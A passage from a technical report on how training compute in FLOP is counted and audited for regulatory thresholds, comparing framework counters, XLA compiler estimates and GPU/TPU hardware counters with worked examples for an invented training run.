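    e, k2, n = w_shape   # one k × n matrix per expert
    return 2 * t * k * n
```

The number of experts, `e`, doesn't appear in the result, because the operation multiplies each input row by only one expert's matrix. A token sent to two experts takes up two rows. If the backward pass uses a separate custom operation, that operation needs its own formula.

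The counter adds whatever the formula returns, even if it is wrong. The example formula in PyTorch's documentation returns 0, which the documentation recommends for operations that need negligible compute. A developer who copied the example without changing that line would leave the operation out of the total. The development version of the documentation also describes `get_unsupported_ops()`, which lists skipped operations, but it mentions this tracking only for "higher-order" operators, which take other functions as inputs. A list of the kernels that took the most time is therefore worth comparing with the operations in the counter's output.

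### One operation or two for a multiply-add

Counting tools differ in whether they count a multiply-add as one operation or two. Hobbhahn found that the packages fvcore, ptflops and pthflops seemed to count one, while the profilers counted two. The original version of PyTorch's counter also counted one, until someone replied in the same forum thread that its results needed doubling, which also made them consistent with XLA's. DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, keeps a separate tally for each convention.

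The one-operation convention is still in use. AIcrowd's *FLOP Counting Model*, the documentation for a tool that limits programs to a fixed number of operations, explicitly adopts it. It also counts each exponential as 16 operations, while many other tools count it as one or ignore it.

Counting each multiply-add as one operation instead of two would turn the invented run's 8.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP into 4.07 × 10²⁴, a larger error than leaving out attention or full recomputation. The simplest check is to have the tool count the operations in a single product of two 256 × 256 matrices. A result of 16,777,216 means the tool counts one operation per multiply-add, and 33,554,432 means it counts two. Doubling is correct only for the multiply-adds in the total, since a plain addition is one operation under either convention.

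### One model, four counts

Etcheverry and colleagues tested how closely different tools agree on the same model. They used TRM, a small network that solves puzzles by applying the same layers repeatedly, rather than one of their cellular automata. They took the existing PyTorch version, rewrote the model in JAX, and counted the operations in one "supervision step", a fixed block of these repetitions, without any training. One variant uses attention on a 30 × 30 grid, and the other uses only ordinary matrix layers on a 9 × 9 Sudoku grid.

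| Method | Attention variant, 30 × 30 (billion FLOP) | Matrix-layer variant, 9 × 9 (billion FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch FlopCounterMode | 238.9 | 25.6 |
| PyTorch profiler | 187.5 | 25.7 |
| JAX, compiled for CPU | 245.2 | 26.2 |
| JAX, compiled for A100 GPU | 243.5 | 25.8 |

The paper uses two methods for its main results, FlopCounterMode and JAX on the CPU, and their counts differ by less than 3%. JAX's count is slightly higher, probably because it includes elementwise operations.

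The PyTorch profiler, a different tool from FlopCounterMode, is the outlier. It agrees with the others on the matrix-layer variant but counts 22% fewer operations than FlopCounterMode on the attention variant. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but judging by the formulas above, the profiler seems to have counted the parameter matrices correctly and missed the attention products altogether. The attention variant has about 7 million parameters and applies its network 15 times per step to each of 900 grid cells. At 2 operations per parameter, this comes to 189 billion operations, almost exactly the profiler's figure. The attention products, for two layers of width 512 without causal masking, add about 50 billion, close to the profiler's shortfall of 51 billion.

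Users have reported similar gaps. In the forum post *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*, one user describes many operations with a count of zero. Another user, in *Discrepancy Between Theoretical and Measured FLOPs/token for LLaMA-4 Scout 17B (MoE)*, compared the profiler's count for a mixture-of-experts model with a formula based on all its parameters. The formula overcounts because it includes inactive experts, but the profiler's count was still much lower after the user corrected for them. Operations missing from the profiler's count are a plausible reason for the remaining gap.

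The close agreement between the other methods is encouraging, but it comes from one small model on one device, and none of the four figures comes from a hardware counter. All four also depend on how the program is written. In Etcheverry and colleagues' cellular automata, typically only 80% of the cells are meant to update at each step, but the code computes an update for every cell and discards a fifth of the results. The program therefore performs 1.25 times as many operations as the method needs, and a tool that counts the program's operations includes the extra ones.

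## Reading the total from the compiled program

A compiler estimate counts the operations in a program after XLA has rewritten it, so it can include work that is missing from both the formula and the source code. But if XLA compiles the invented run's 80 layers as a loop and counts only one pass through it, the estimate is too low by a factor of 39.

### How XLA adds up the cost

XLA represents a program as a graph of operations in its own language, HLO. Each operation, such as a matrix product, an addition or a loop, has fixed tensor shapes. The compiler then changes the graph in a series of passes that simplify arithmetic, divide the work among chips, and fuse neighbouring operations into a single kernel so that the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

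A component called HloCostAnalysis walks through the graph and adds up the cost of each operation. *Cost Models in XLA GPU*, by thomasjoerg, explains that XLA's version for GPUs has a function for each kind of operation, which returns its cost on a given type of hardware. OpenXLA's *LHS Cost Model*, which describes the estimates XLA uses for scheduling, gives the usual rule for matrix products as 2 × b × m × n × k, where b is the number of products in a batch.

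XLA makes these estimates to decide what to fuse. To estimate compute time, it multiplies the operation count by the clock cycles each operation needs and divides by the number of parallel threads. It then takes the larger of this and the time needed to move the data, and adds the overhead of launching a kernel. When thomasjoerg plotted predicted times against measured ones, he found outliers, mostly within one order of magnitude. That is accurate enough for choosing between two versions of a program, but not for a legal total. Most of the uncertainty is in the timing, however. The shapes of the matrices alone determine how many multiply-adds a matrix product needs, so the count for matrix products should be exact.

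### Getting the figure from JAX

For a function `train_step` that performs one training step, a developer can read the compiler estimate like this:

```python
compiled = jax.jit(train_step).lower(state, batch).compile()
cost = compiled.cost_analysis()
if isinstance(cost, list):      # older versions of JAX
    cost = cost[0]
print(cost['flops'])
```

The inputs `state` and `batch` can be stand-ins that have only a shape and a number format, so you can get the count without loading 70 billion parameters. The result covers one call of the function, which here is one training step.

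The code checks for a list because JAX changed the format of the result. JAX's developers once planned to let one executable contain several HLO programs, with a separate cost for each. They never finished this, and *Compute cost-analysis on only one HLO module*, a change to JAX's source code, prepared for returning a single set of figures. According to JAX's reference, the function returns `None` if the compiler provides no analysis. A script that treats `None` as zero would leave that part of the run out of the total without warning.

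Developers can also call `cost_analysis()` before `compile()`. According to a comment in an older release of JAX's *stages.py*, the resulting figure ignores compiler optimizations, which "may drastically affect the cost". An auditor should therefore ask which of the two figures a developer used.

The auditor may be able to repeat the compilation without the developer's hardware. OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* describes how to save a program's HLO and use a file of a GPU's specifications to compile it for that GPU on a machine that doesn't have one. Autotuning complicates this because XLA picks the fastest kernels by trying them on the real chip. The auditor has either to load the developer's saved autotuning results or to switch autotuning off, which could produce a different executable from the one that ran.

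### One chip or all of them

JAX's documentation doesn't specify whether the figure covers one chip or the whole cluster, but it probably depends on whether the estimate is made before or after compilation. When a developer spreads a program over many chips, XLA normally produces one executable, which every chip runs on its own share of the data. The shapes in that executable are those of one chip's share, so an estimate made after compilation should cover one chip. An estimate made before compilation normally uses the full shapes, so it should cover all the chips.

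Suppose each step of the invented run processes 2,048 sequences, or 16.8 million tokens. With attention written as ordinary matrix products and no recomputation, the step takes about 8.0 × 10¹⁸ operations. Each of the 16,384 chips does about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ of them. Confusing the per-chip figure with the total would change the result by a factor of 16,384, an error that should be easy to notice.

Multiplying one chip's figure by the number of chips can still leave a smaller discrepancy. If several chips each calculate the same result because that is faster than sending it between them, the total includes the duplicates. These are executed operations but not model operations, and the figure from before compilation doesn't include them. If different groups of chips use different executables, each group needs a separate count.

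The simplest check is to compile the product of an M×K matrix and a K×N matrix, split evenly over eight chips. If the compiler's estimate is an eighth of the full product's 2MNK operations, it covers only one chip.

### Recomputation that the compiler adds

A formula can include activation recomputation only if the person using it knows that the recomputation happens. The XLA compiler can also add recomputation of its own, called rematerialization. If a program would need too much memory, XLA may discard an intermediate result and insert instructions to calculate it again later. These extra operations appear in the compiled graph, but not in the source code or a framework counter's output.

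For example, XLA might repeat the product of queries and keys in every layer of the invented model, which would add about 1.9 × 10²³ operations over the whole run, or 2%. The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, but to do so they need to separate it from the rest. OpenXLA's *HLO Op Stats Tool* explains that XProf, Google's profiler for XLA programs, uses information from the compiler to mark each operation that belongs to a rematerialization and charts the share of time these operations take.

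The compiler also removes work, such as calculations whose results the program never uses. Comparing the estimates from before and after compilation shows only the net change, which may be small even when the compiler has added and removed a lot of work.

### Eighty layers in one loop

JAX programs commonly implement the 80 layers with either an ordinary Python loop or JAX's `scan` function. With the Python loop, JAX copies the layer into the program 80 times, which creates a very large graph that takes a long time to compile. The graph from `scan` contains the layer once, inside a single loop operation, so it compiles faster, which makes `scan` attractive for large models.

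Older versions of XLA charged a loop for a single iteration, because a compiler can't always tell in advance how many times a loop will run. JAX's reference for `cost_analysis` contains no rule for loops, so anyone who relies on the figure should test the installed version and record its number. The following program multiplies a matrix by ten others, first with `scan` and then with a Python loop:

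```python
import jax, jax.numpy as jnp

x = jax.ShapeDtypeStruct((256, 256), jnp.float32)
w = jax.ShapeDtypeStruct((10, 256, 256), jnp.float32)

def looped(x, w):
    return jax.lax.scan(lambda h, m: (h @ m, None), x, w)[0]

def unrolled(x, w):
    for i in range(10):
        x = x @ w[i]
    return x

for f in (looped, unrolled):
    cost = jax.jit(f).lower(x, w).compile().cost_analysis()
    cost = cost[0] if isinstance(cost, list) else cost
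    print(cost['flops'])
```

The ten products take 335.5 million operations. If the first result is close to 33.6 million and the second is close to 335.5 million, XLA has counted only one iteration of the loop. A first result between the two would suggest that the compiler unrolled part of the loop. The test should use the same type of chip as the training run, because XLA optimizes differently for each type.

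The effect would be large in the invented run. If the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 and separate input and output matrices, the output matrix, which is outside the loop, takes 6.3 billion operations per token. Each layer takes 5.9 billion. The table compares three ways of reading the estimate.

| Reading | Operations per token (billion) | Total for the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 layers plus the output matrix | 478 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
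| Loop charged once: 1 layer plus the output matrix | 12.2 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| The charged-once figure, multiplied by 80 | 975 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

The first total is correct for this program. It is higher than the formula estimate of 8.14 × 10²⁴, mainly because XLA counts the operations in attention from the tensor shapes, which are the same with or without a causal mask.

Someone who spots the error in the second row might try to fix it by multiplying by the number of layers. The result is about twice the correct figure and well above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, because it counts the output matrix 80 times as well. A better method is to compile two small versions of the model, with one layer and with two, using a Python loop. If C(n) is the estimate for n layers, then

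C(80) = C(1) + 79 × (C(2) − C(1))

The difference between the small versions' counts is the number of operations in one layer. The estimate for the large model is therefore 12.2 + 79 × 5.9, or 478 billion operations per token. This method assumes that all layers are identical and that XLA optimizes the small models in the same way as the large one. The second assumption may not hold for rematerialization, since small models need less memory.

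Loops can also be nested. Developers often divide a batch into parts and add up the gradients before updating the parameters. If a second `scan` looped over eight such parts and XLA counted the body of each loop only once, the total would fall to 2.7 × 10²², which is below even the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models.

Some researchers avoid the problem by accounting for loops separately. Etcheverry and colleagues multiply XLA's estimate for a single step of their model by the number of repetitions. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a custom counter for JAX programs that multiplies the operation count of a loop's body by the number of iterations.

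### Branches and fused operations

Conditional branches cause a similar problem, because the compiler can't determine which side the program will take. The counter in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* uses the side with more operations, as older versions of XLA did. This gives an upper limit, which can be much too high if that side rarely runs. Suppose a training step contains a branch that evaluates the model on another batch of the same size once every 100 steps. The evaluation is a forward pass, with a third of the operations of a normal step. It adds 0.3% to the executed operations but raises the estimate by 33%.

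Fusion causes less trouble, because the count for a fused operation is the sum of the counts for the operations inside it, which XProf lets users expand and see. However, fusion can add work. A kernel that calculates an input as part of a matrix product may have to recalculate the same values for several tiles of the output. thomasjoerg notes that larger tiles reduce this recomputation. In a transformer, the recomputation mostly affects elementwise operations, which take little compute, so it should hardly change the total.

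An estimate can be very inaccurate when simple operations make up a large share of the work, as in an older example from TVM, another compiler for machine learning. In the forum thread *FLOPs Computation in AutoTVM and Ansor*, a user reports that TVM's tuning tools counted 1,886,976 operations for a small convolution. The user expected 677,376, based on 192 channels, a 14 × 14 output, a 3 × 3 filter and two operations per multiply-add.

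The difference comes from padding. The program surrounded the 28 × 28 input with a border of zeros and checked whether each position was in the border or the real input. Each check has four comparisons joined by three "ands", which TVM counted as seven operations. The padded input has 30 × 30 positions in each of 192 channels, so the checks add 30 × 30 × 192 × 7 = 1,209,600 operations, which is exactly the excess. None of them is floating-point arithmetic. Someone replied in the thread that the tool also counted integer operations because it had to work for integer models, and that the result was a rough estimate that people shouldn't use as an accurate metric.

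The same mistake would be negligible in the invented run. Each value entering an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix is used in 8,192 multiply-adds, compared with only a few for each input value of the small convolution, so seven extra operations per value would add less than 0.05%.

### Custom kernels

Engineers write custom kernels when the compiler's own version of an operation is too slow, and attention is a common case. In the compiled graph, such a kernel appears as a single call to an outside routine. XLA has the routine's input and output shapes but no description of its arithmetic. The shapes aren't enough to determine the operation count, because two kernels with the same shapes can do very different amounts of work. For example, one attention kernel may skip the half of the scores that a causal mask removes, while another calculates all of them.

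OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, acknowledges that the compiler has no cost model for custom kernels on TPUs. As a result, XProf reports 0.0 GFLOP/s and 0% use of the matrix units even while such a kernel is running. OpenXLA's test case is an attention kernel that ran ten times in 28.4 milliseconds on a TPU v6e. If the kernel's stated dimensions mean 8 attention heads, 4,096 tokens and 128 numbers per head, the ten runs together involved up to 690 billion operations.

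The kernel's author can supply a figure instead. Pallas, JAX's system for writing custom kernels, accepts an optional argument called `cost_estimate`, which is empty by default according to JAX's reference. EasyDeL, a library for JAX, has a function that prepares such an estimate for an attention kernel designed for sequences of different lengths. The function uses only the shapes of the inputs. The shape of the list of lengths gives the number of sequences but not their lengths, so the estimate can't account for the work that the kernel skips for short sequences.

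JAX's reference doesn't explain what the compiler does with the author's figure, so whether it reaches `cost_analysis` also needs testing. If it does, the total for the invented run depends partly on a number entered by hand. For the same work on the chips, the estimate would be 7.4 × 10²⁴ with attention in a custom kernel and no cost supplied, 8.0 × 10²⁴ if the author allowed for the causal mask, and 8.6 × 10²⁴ if the author counted the full context. The shortfall from supplying no cost would be much larger for a mixture-of-experts model with a custom kernel for the experts' matrix products, because the estimate would omit most of the arithmetic.

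Matrix products on NVIDIA chips could in principle have the same problem, since XLA often passes them to the cuBLAS library. Compiling a single product of known size for the GPU shows whether XLA still counts its operations.

An auditor should ask for a list of all custom calls in the executable, with the time each takes and the operation count assigned to it. A call that takes a lot of time but has an operation count of zero is a gap in the total. For TPUs, OpenXLA recommends a command that breaks a kernel down into low-level instructions, but part of this breakdown is also estimated, because XProf's runtime trace records timestamps only at some points and fills in the times between them from a table of estimated cycles.

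### Compiler estimates in a profiler

The profiler XProf reports an operation rate that is only partly measured. OpenXLA's *HLO Op Profile Tool* explains that XProf divides the compiler's operation count by the measured running time. If the product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices took 1.5 milliseconds, XProf would divide the compiler's count of 1.1 trillion operations by that time and report about 733 TFLOP/s, although nothing on the chip had counted the operations.

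Multiplying the rate by the time therefore gives back the compiler estimate, so the match isn't evidence that the estimate is right. Utilization has the same problem, because XProf calculates it by dividing the rate by the chip's peak. Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026) notes that traditional profiling relies heavily on these static cost models, which can't capture what happens at run time. XProf can sample TPU hardware counters during a run, but only from the seventh generation onward.

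XProf does measure how often each operation ran, so an auditor can use it to correct the loop problem. A matrix product inside the 80-layer loop should appear with 80 occurrences for each forward pass. The auditor can multiply the compiler's estimate for a single execution of each operation by its number of occurrences, then add up the results. This also handles branches, because operations on the side that didn't run have no occurrences. Custom kernels would still need a separate estimate.

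XProf offers two versions of the rate, and only "Model GFLOPS/s", which uses the compiler's count unchanged, is suitable for a legal total. "Normalized GFLOPS/s" adjusts the count for numerical precision, by default to the BF16 equivalent, which is useful for judging how busy a chip is. A TPU v6e can do twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit integer format as in BF16, so an 8-bit operation would presumably count as half. But the Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, so a developer who added up normalized figures for a run in a low-precision format could report too small a total.

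## Measuring the total on the chip

Readings from hardware counters give a total of about 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the invented run, 45% more than the formula estimate of 8.14 × 10²⁴. Both figures can be correct, because the counter total also includes recomputation, padding and repeated steps. The counter total is itself calculated from readings of how busy the matrix units were, and it has its own sources of error.

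### Detailed profilers and fleet monitors

Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler for individual kernels, can count the operations each kernel performs. In the forum thread *Number of floating point operations in one HMMA instruction*, someone asks how many operations a single Tensor Core instruction performs. The reply is that the number varies between instructions and chips, and that the profiler has ready-made operation counts. The profiler keeps a separate count for each number format, such as BF16 inputs with 32-bit results.

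This is the closest thing to a direct count, but it is impractical for a run that lasts weeks or months. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains that the chip can collect only a limited number of counters at once. If the user asks for more, the profiler runs the same kernel several times. Before the first pass, it saves the memory the kernel can access, and before each later pass it restores whatever the kernel has overwritten. It can instead run the whole program once for each group of counters. With three groups, a 20-day run would take at least 60 days.

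Collecting only one counter can avoid the repeats. But the profiler still intercepts every kernel launch. In its usual mode it also runs kernels one at a time, whereas large training runs depend on overlapping computation with communication between chips.

The profiler also changes the chip's speed. In the thread *Discrepancy in Tensor Core FP16 Performance Ceiling on H100 SXM Observed*, a user expected a limit of about 900 TFLOP/s and saw about 700. By default, Nsight Compute locks the chip to its base clock so that repeated passes are comparable, and this H100 was running at 1.39 GHz. A slower clock doesn't change the number of operations in a kernel, so the count is still valid, but the measured speed isn't representative of normal training.

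Nsight Compute is therefore best for short tests. As with a framework counter, an auditor could measure one training step and multiply by the number of steps, about 1.07 million for the invented run. This works only if the steps are alike.

A fleet monitor such as DCGM, NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring tool, is the practical choice for measuring a whole run. It reads a few counters continuously at low overhead and needs no changes to the training program. By default it reports once a second, and each value for the matrix units is an average over the interval, so it includes activity between readings. A value of 20% could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors were fully busy for the whole interval or that all of them were fully busy for a fifth of it, but the total is the same either way.

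But the record can have gaps. DCGM conflicts with the detailed profilers because they use the same counters, so NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM while a profiler is in use. While paused, DCGM returns blank values. If engineers paused it for one of the 20 days and a script treated the blanks as zeros, the total would be about 5% too low. DCGM can also return false zeros if someone requests frequent readings of counters that the chip can't collect together. These are harder to spot because they look like readings from an idle chip.

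### From busy cycles to operations

Pedersen and colleagues derive OFU from the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are busy. If a busy unit works at its full rate, this share tells us how many operations the chip performs per cycle, compared with the maximum:

busy share = busy cycles / all cycles ≈ operations per cycle / peak operations per cycle

The chip slows down when it gets too hot or draws too much power, so there are fewer cycles in each second. Multiplying by the clock ratio corrects for this:

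OFU = busy share × (actual clock / maximum clock) ≈ FLOP/s / peak FLOP/s

An example in NVIDIA's documentation shows why the correction matters. The matrix units of an A100 running a test load were busy for about 93% of cycles, but the chip reached only about 253 TFLOP/s, or 81% of its published peak of 312. A clock at 87% of its maximum would explain the difference, although the example doesn't include a clock reading.

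Converting OFU into a number of operations requires the chip's peak rate. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors with four Tensor Cores each. According to the reference page *peak flops*, each Tensor Core does 512 BF16 multiply-adds per cycle, so a multiprocessor does 4 × 512 × 2 = 4,096 operations. Pedersen and colleagues give the maximum clock for this work as 1,830 MHz. The peak rate is therefore

132 × 4,096 × 1,830 × 10⁶ = 989.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s

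This agrees with NVIDIA's published figure of 989 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA also quotes a figure twice as high, for matrices in which a fixed pattern of entries is zero. The chip skips the multiplications by those zeros, so it doesn't do twice as much arithmetic. An auditor who used the doubled peak for an ordinary run would double the total.

Suppose the matrix units in the invented run were busy for 52.5% of cycles and the clock averaged 1,464 MHz, which is 80% of the maximum. OFU is then 0.525 × 0.8 = 0.42. The run lasted 20 days, or 1,728,000 seconds, so the total is

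16,384 × 1,728,000 × 989.4 × 10¹² × 0.42 ≈ 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is the European Commission's "hardware-based" formula with OFU as the utilization. The result is above the 10²⁵ threshold, before the developer subtracts any recomputation.

### Tile padding

The number of operations that padding adds depends on the size of the tiles. For an M×K matrix times a K×N matrix, with tiles of T_M × T_N in the output, the kernel rounds the dimensions up to

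M′ = ⌈M / T_M⌉ × T_M and N′ = ⌈N / T_N⌉ × T_N

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The kernel rounds K up in the same way, and the chip executes 2M′N′K′ operations instead of 2MNK.

The product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices divides evenly into 256 × 128 tiles, but cuBLAS may choose another tile size. One kernel in the paper has "256x160" in its name, which is its tile size. The 8,192 rows fill exactly 32 of these tiles, but the 8,192 columns fill 51.2, so the kernel uses 52 and computes 8,320 columns. If K needs no rounding, the chip executes 1.6% more operations than necessary.

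Many recent kernels also group their tiles into clusters and have to compute whole clusters. The same kernel's name ends in "2x1", which means that its clusters are two tiles high. A matrix with 8,448 rows fits exactly into 33 tiles, but the kernel has to compute 34, which adds 3% to the operation count.

Pedersen and colleagues measured the extra work from padding for square matrices on the H100 and the newer GB200. For matrices with sides that were multiples of 128 and at least 4,096, it averaged 2–3% and reached about 9%. For other large sizes, it averaged around 5% and reached about 12%. For sides below 512, it could exceed 50%. If padding averaged 2–3% in the invented run, it would account for 2.3 to 3.4 × 10²³ of the operations in the counter total.

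An auditor can correct for padding without knowing anything about the model's design, but would need a short profile of the run to get the kernel names and matrix shapes. For kernels in NVIDIA's nvJet family, operation counts calculated using the tile and cluster sizes in the kernel name matched Nsight Compute's count to within 1,000 operations in every case tested. Kernel names in other families don't include all of these details.

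*Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) found larger gaps for complete models. It compared formula estimates with Nsight Compute's measurements for five models, which were run on an RTX 3090 without being trained. The measured count was 15% higher than the estimate for the language model BERT Large and 58% higher for MobileNet, a small image classifier. Many of MobileNet's layers had dimensions that fit poorly into tiles of 64 or 128. Adjusting one layer to fit reduced its gap to below 6%.

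Padding can't explain the gap for YOLO, an object detector, whose measured count was 4% lower than the estimate. The researchers also assumed they could multiply every Tensor Core reading by 2,048, but the right factor can differ between instructions.

A large dense language model should be closer to the 2–3% average, because most of its matrices are large. Mixture-of-experts models are more difficult because each expert may receive only a few tokens at a time. If an expert received 300 tokens and the tiles were 256 rows high, the chip would compute 512 rows, or 71% more than necessary.

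### Clock readings

DCGM averages the busy share over an interval, but its clock reading is a snapshot. Pedersen and colleagues tracked an H100's clock while the GPU repeatedly multiplied two large BF16 matrices. The clock varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz, with a mean of 1,352 MHz, so a single reading could make OFU up to 15% too high or 11% too low.

Over a long run, these errors mostly cancel out. The researchers recorded both counters on a GB200 every second for 3,000 seconds, then checked how much the result changed with fewer readings. With one reading every 30 seconds, OFU stayed within 0.22 percentage points of the full result in 95% of cases. For an OFU of 42%, that is a relative error of about 0.5%. The test had only about 100 readings at this interval, whereas the invented run would have 57,600 per chip. DCGM averages the busy share over at most 30 seconds, so readings shouldn't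 be further apart than that.

The order of the calculation matters more. The auditor should multiply each busy share by the clock reading for the same interval before averaging. Suppose the matrix units are 80% busy at 1,350 MHz for half the run and 10% busy at 1,830 MHz for the other half. The correct OFU is 34.5%. Averaging the busy shares and the clock readings separately gives 39.1%, which would make the total 13% too high.

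The maximum clock is another potential source of error. The H100's multiprocessors can run at 1,980 MHz, but in BF16 its Tensor Cores reach only 1,830. If someone calculated OFU with 1,980 and multiplied it by the 989.4 TFLOP/s peak, the total for the invented run would fall to 1.09 × 10²⁵. Using 1,830 for OFU and 1,980 for the peak would raise it to 1.27 × 10²⁵. If the same value appears in both places, it cancels out, and the total depends only on the actual clock:

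total = chips × seconds × busy share × actual clock × 132 × 4,096

NVIDIA hasn't published a separate Tensor Core clock for the GB200. Pedersen and colleagues use the multiprocessors' clock of 2,062 MHz, which reproduces the published peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s.

### Number formats

The busy share doesn't depend on the number format, which makes it convenient for monitoring efficiency but a problem for counting operations. In one busy cycle, an H100 does twice as many operations in the 8-bit FP8 format as in BF16, and half as many in TF32, a format for work that would otherwise use 32-bit numbers. The same OFU can therefore correspond to very different totals.

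For a run with several formats, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak:

effective peak = total operations / sum of (operations in each format / peak for that format)

Suppose a variant of the invented run did three quarters of its operations in FP8 and the rest in BF16. Its effective peak would be 989.4 / (0.75/2 + 0.25), or 1,583 TFLOP/s. At the same OFU and duration, the total would be 1.88 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor who used the BF16 peak would report 1.18 × 10²⁵, 37% too low.

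DCGM doesn't provide the share of operations in each format. The auditor has to get it from a formula or from a short test with Nsight Compute, so a counter total for mixed-precision training depends partly on another count. The source code may not show the share either, because cuBLAS can send TF32 work to kernels that make heavy use of the FP16 hardware.

Pedersen and colleagues saw the effect of number formats in a training run on 6,144 GB200 chips. While debugging, the engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats to BF16 alone. OFU rose, but the number of operations per second stayed roughly the same. Anyone who used a single peak rate to convert OFU into operations per second for the whole run would have recorded an increase that hadn't happened.

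DCGM's reading for the matrix units combines integer and floating-point instructions. This matters for the EU's threshold but not for California's.

### Arithmetic outside the matrix units

OFU leaves out all operations that run on the chip's ordinary cores, such as activation functions and normalization. This hardly matters for transformers. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a transformer layer. The other 0.2% would add about 2.4 × 10²² operations to the invented run, much less than the uncertainty from padding.

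OFU would miss much of the work in a model that relied mainly on elementwise arithmetic or ran matrix products on the ordinary cores. DCGM has a separate reading for the 32-bit pipeline in these cores. A high value alongside low matrix-unit activity would be a sign of this problem, but it wouldn't show how much work OFU was missing, because the reading also includes integer instructions.

### Counters on Google's TPUs

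TPUs have hardware counters too, and XProf uses them to calculate how busy the matrix units are. According to OpenXLA's *Utilization Viewer*, a matrix unit can accept one instruction every eight cycles, so XProf divides the number of matrix instructions by one eighth of the number of cycles. If a unit executed 50 million instructions in a billion cycles, its utilization would be 50 million / 125 million, or 40%. Multiplying the utilization by the peak rate at the chip's actual clock speed and by the profiled time gives an estimate of the operations executed.

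According to OpenXLA's *Perf Counters*, a profile usually contains one sample, because XProf clears the counters at the start and reads them at the end. From TPU v7 onward, XProf can also sample repeatedly, with a minimum interval of one microsecond according to OpenXLA's *XProf Kernel User Guide*. It can instead take a sample when a particular event occurs, such as the start of a custom kernel. An auditor could use these event-triggered samples to check whether a kernel that the compiler estimate counts as zero does matrix work.

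XProf also lets users compare hardware counters directly with the compiler estimate. Its roofline chart plots a program's operations per second against its operations per byte of data moved. According to OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, the chart has two points for the whole profile, one with a rate from XLA's cost model and one with a rate from hardware counters. If the counter-based rate is much higher, custom kernels with no cost estimate are a likely cause, though padding could also contribute.

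In June 2026, Google published a "Hierarchy of Trust" for XProf's figures. It puts readings from hardware registers at the top, labeled "100% Trustworthy". Estimates that rely on XLA's cost model rank lower, and Google advises using them with caution.

The ranking makes sense for engineers who want to know whether a matrix unit was busy or waiting for data, but "100% trustworthy" is too strong for a legal total. Even an untampered reading must be converted into FLOP using the right peak rate and number format, and the result includes padding and recomputation. A compiler estimate may be closer to the number of model operations if the program has no custom kernels and XLA counts the program's loops correctly.

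Some tracks on XProf's timeline come partly from static analysis of the compiled program, although they look like measurements. This applies to the tracks for low-level instruction bundles, the groups of instructions that a TPU core issues in each cycle. XProf measures when a section of the program runs, but it derives the utilization it displays for that section from the instructions. A static estimate can show the matrix unit as fully used even when it is stalled waiting for data.

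Google has described these tracks inconsistently. *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026), from March, presents their utilization figures as an alternative to static compiler estimates, but the June post attributes them to static analysis. OpenXLA's guide also describes the bundles as static and says that tracing them does not show detailed run-time behaviour. An auditor should instead use the tracks that show run-time counters. The height of those tracks is a raw count, not a percentage, so a rise of 100 busy cycles in an interval of 1,000 cycles means 10% utilization.

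Detailed profiles can't cover a long TPU run. XProf's continuous mode keeps only about the last 90 seconds of data, in a buffer of roughly 2 gigabytes. For a continuous record, Google Cloud offers TensorCore utilization, which its *Monitor TPUs* defines as the operations performed in a sample period divided by the number the hardware supports. An auditor needs this kind of ratio, but the definition doesn't specify which operations count. On a TPU, "TensorCore" means a whole core, including its vector and scalar units, whereas NVIDIA's Tensor Cores are only matrix units.

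The sampling is also much thinner than DCGM's. According to Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library*, the library measures this figure for 10 microseconds in every second, and users can't change the rate. Over 20 days, that is about 17 seconds of observation per chip. Random errors would still average out over so many samples, but regular ones might not. If each training step took exactly one second, every sample could fall at the same point in the step, such as during a large matrix product or while the chip was waiting for data.

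An auditor can guard against this by taking short counter profiles at irregular times and comparing them with the continuous record. The overhead should be small, since OpenXLA's *XProf* puts it at typically less than 1% on TPUs while a profile is running.

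## When tensor shapes change or the program is recompiled

Suppose the invented run used smaller batches at the start and a longer context at the end. XLA would then compile at least three versions of the training step. An engineer who profiled one step and multiplied by the number of steps could get anything from 5.0 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on which step they profiled. The correct total, found by adding the compiler estimates for every step, is 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

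### Adding up several executables

A compiler estimate belongs to one executable, which accepts only particular tensor shapes and number formats. If a program passes anything else to a function compiled in advance, JAX stops with an error. Ordinary `jax.jit` code compiles another executable instead and carries on. The total for a run is therefore

total = sum over all executables of (estimate × number of executions)

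If the estimates cover one chip, each product must also be multiplied by the number of chips that ran the executable. The table applies the calculation to the modified run, where the estimates cover all chips together and attention is written as ordinary matrix products.

| Stage | Sequences × context | Tokens (trillion) | Executions | Estimate per execution (FLOP) | Product (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
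| Small batches | 1,024 × 8,192 | 3 | 357,628 | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Main stage | 2,048 × 8,192 | 14.5 | 864,267 | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Long context | 128 × 131,072 | 0.5 | 29,802 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 7.2 × 10²³ |

The run has about 1.25 million steps. Multiplying the estimate for one main-stage step by 1.25 million gives 1.004 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 10% too high and just over the EU threshold. Dividing the estimate by the number of tokens in that step and multiplying by the run's 18 trillion tokens is more accurate, because it corrects for the small batches. The result is still 5% too low because it leaves out the extra attention operations in the last stage.

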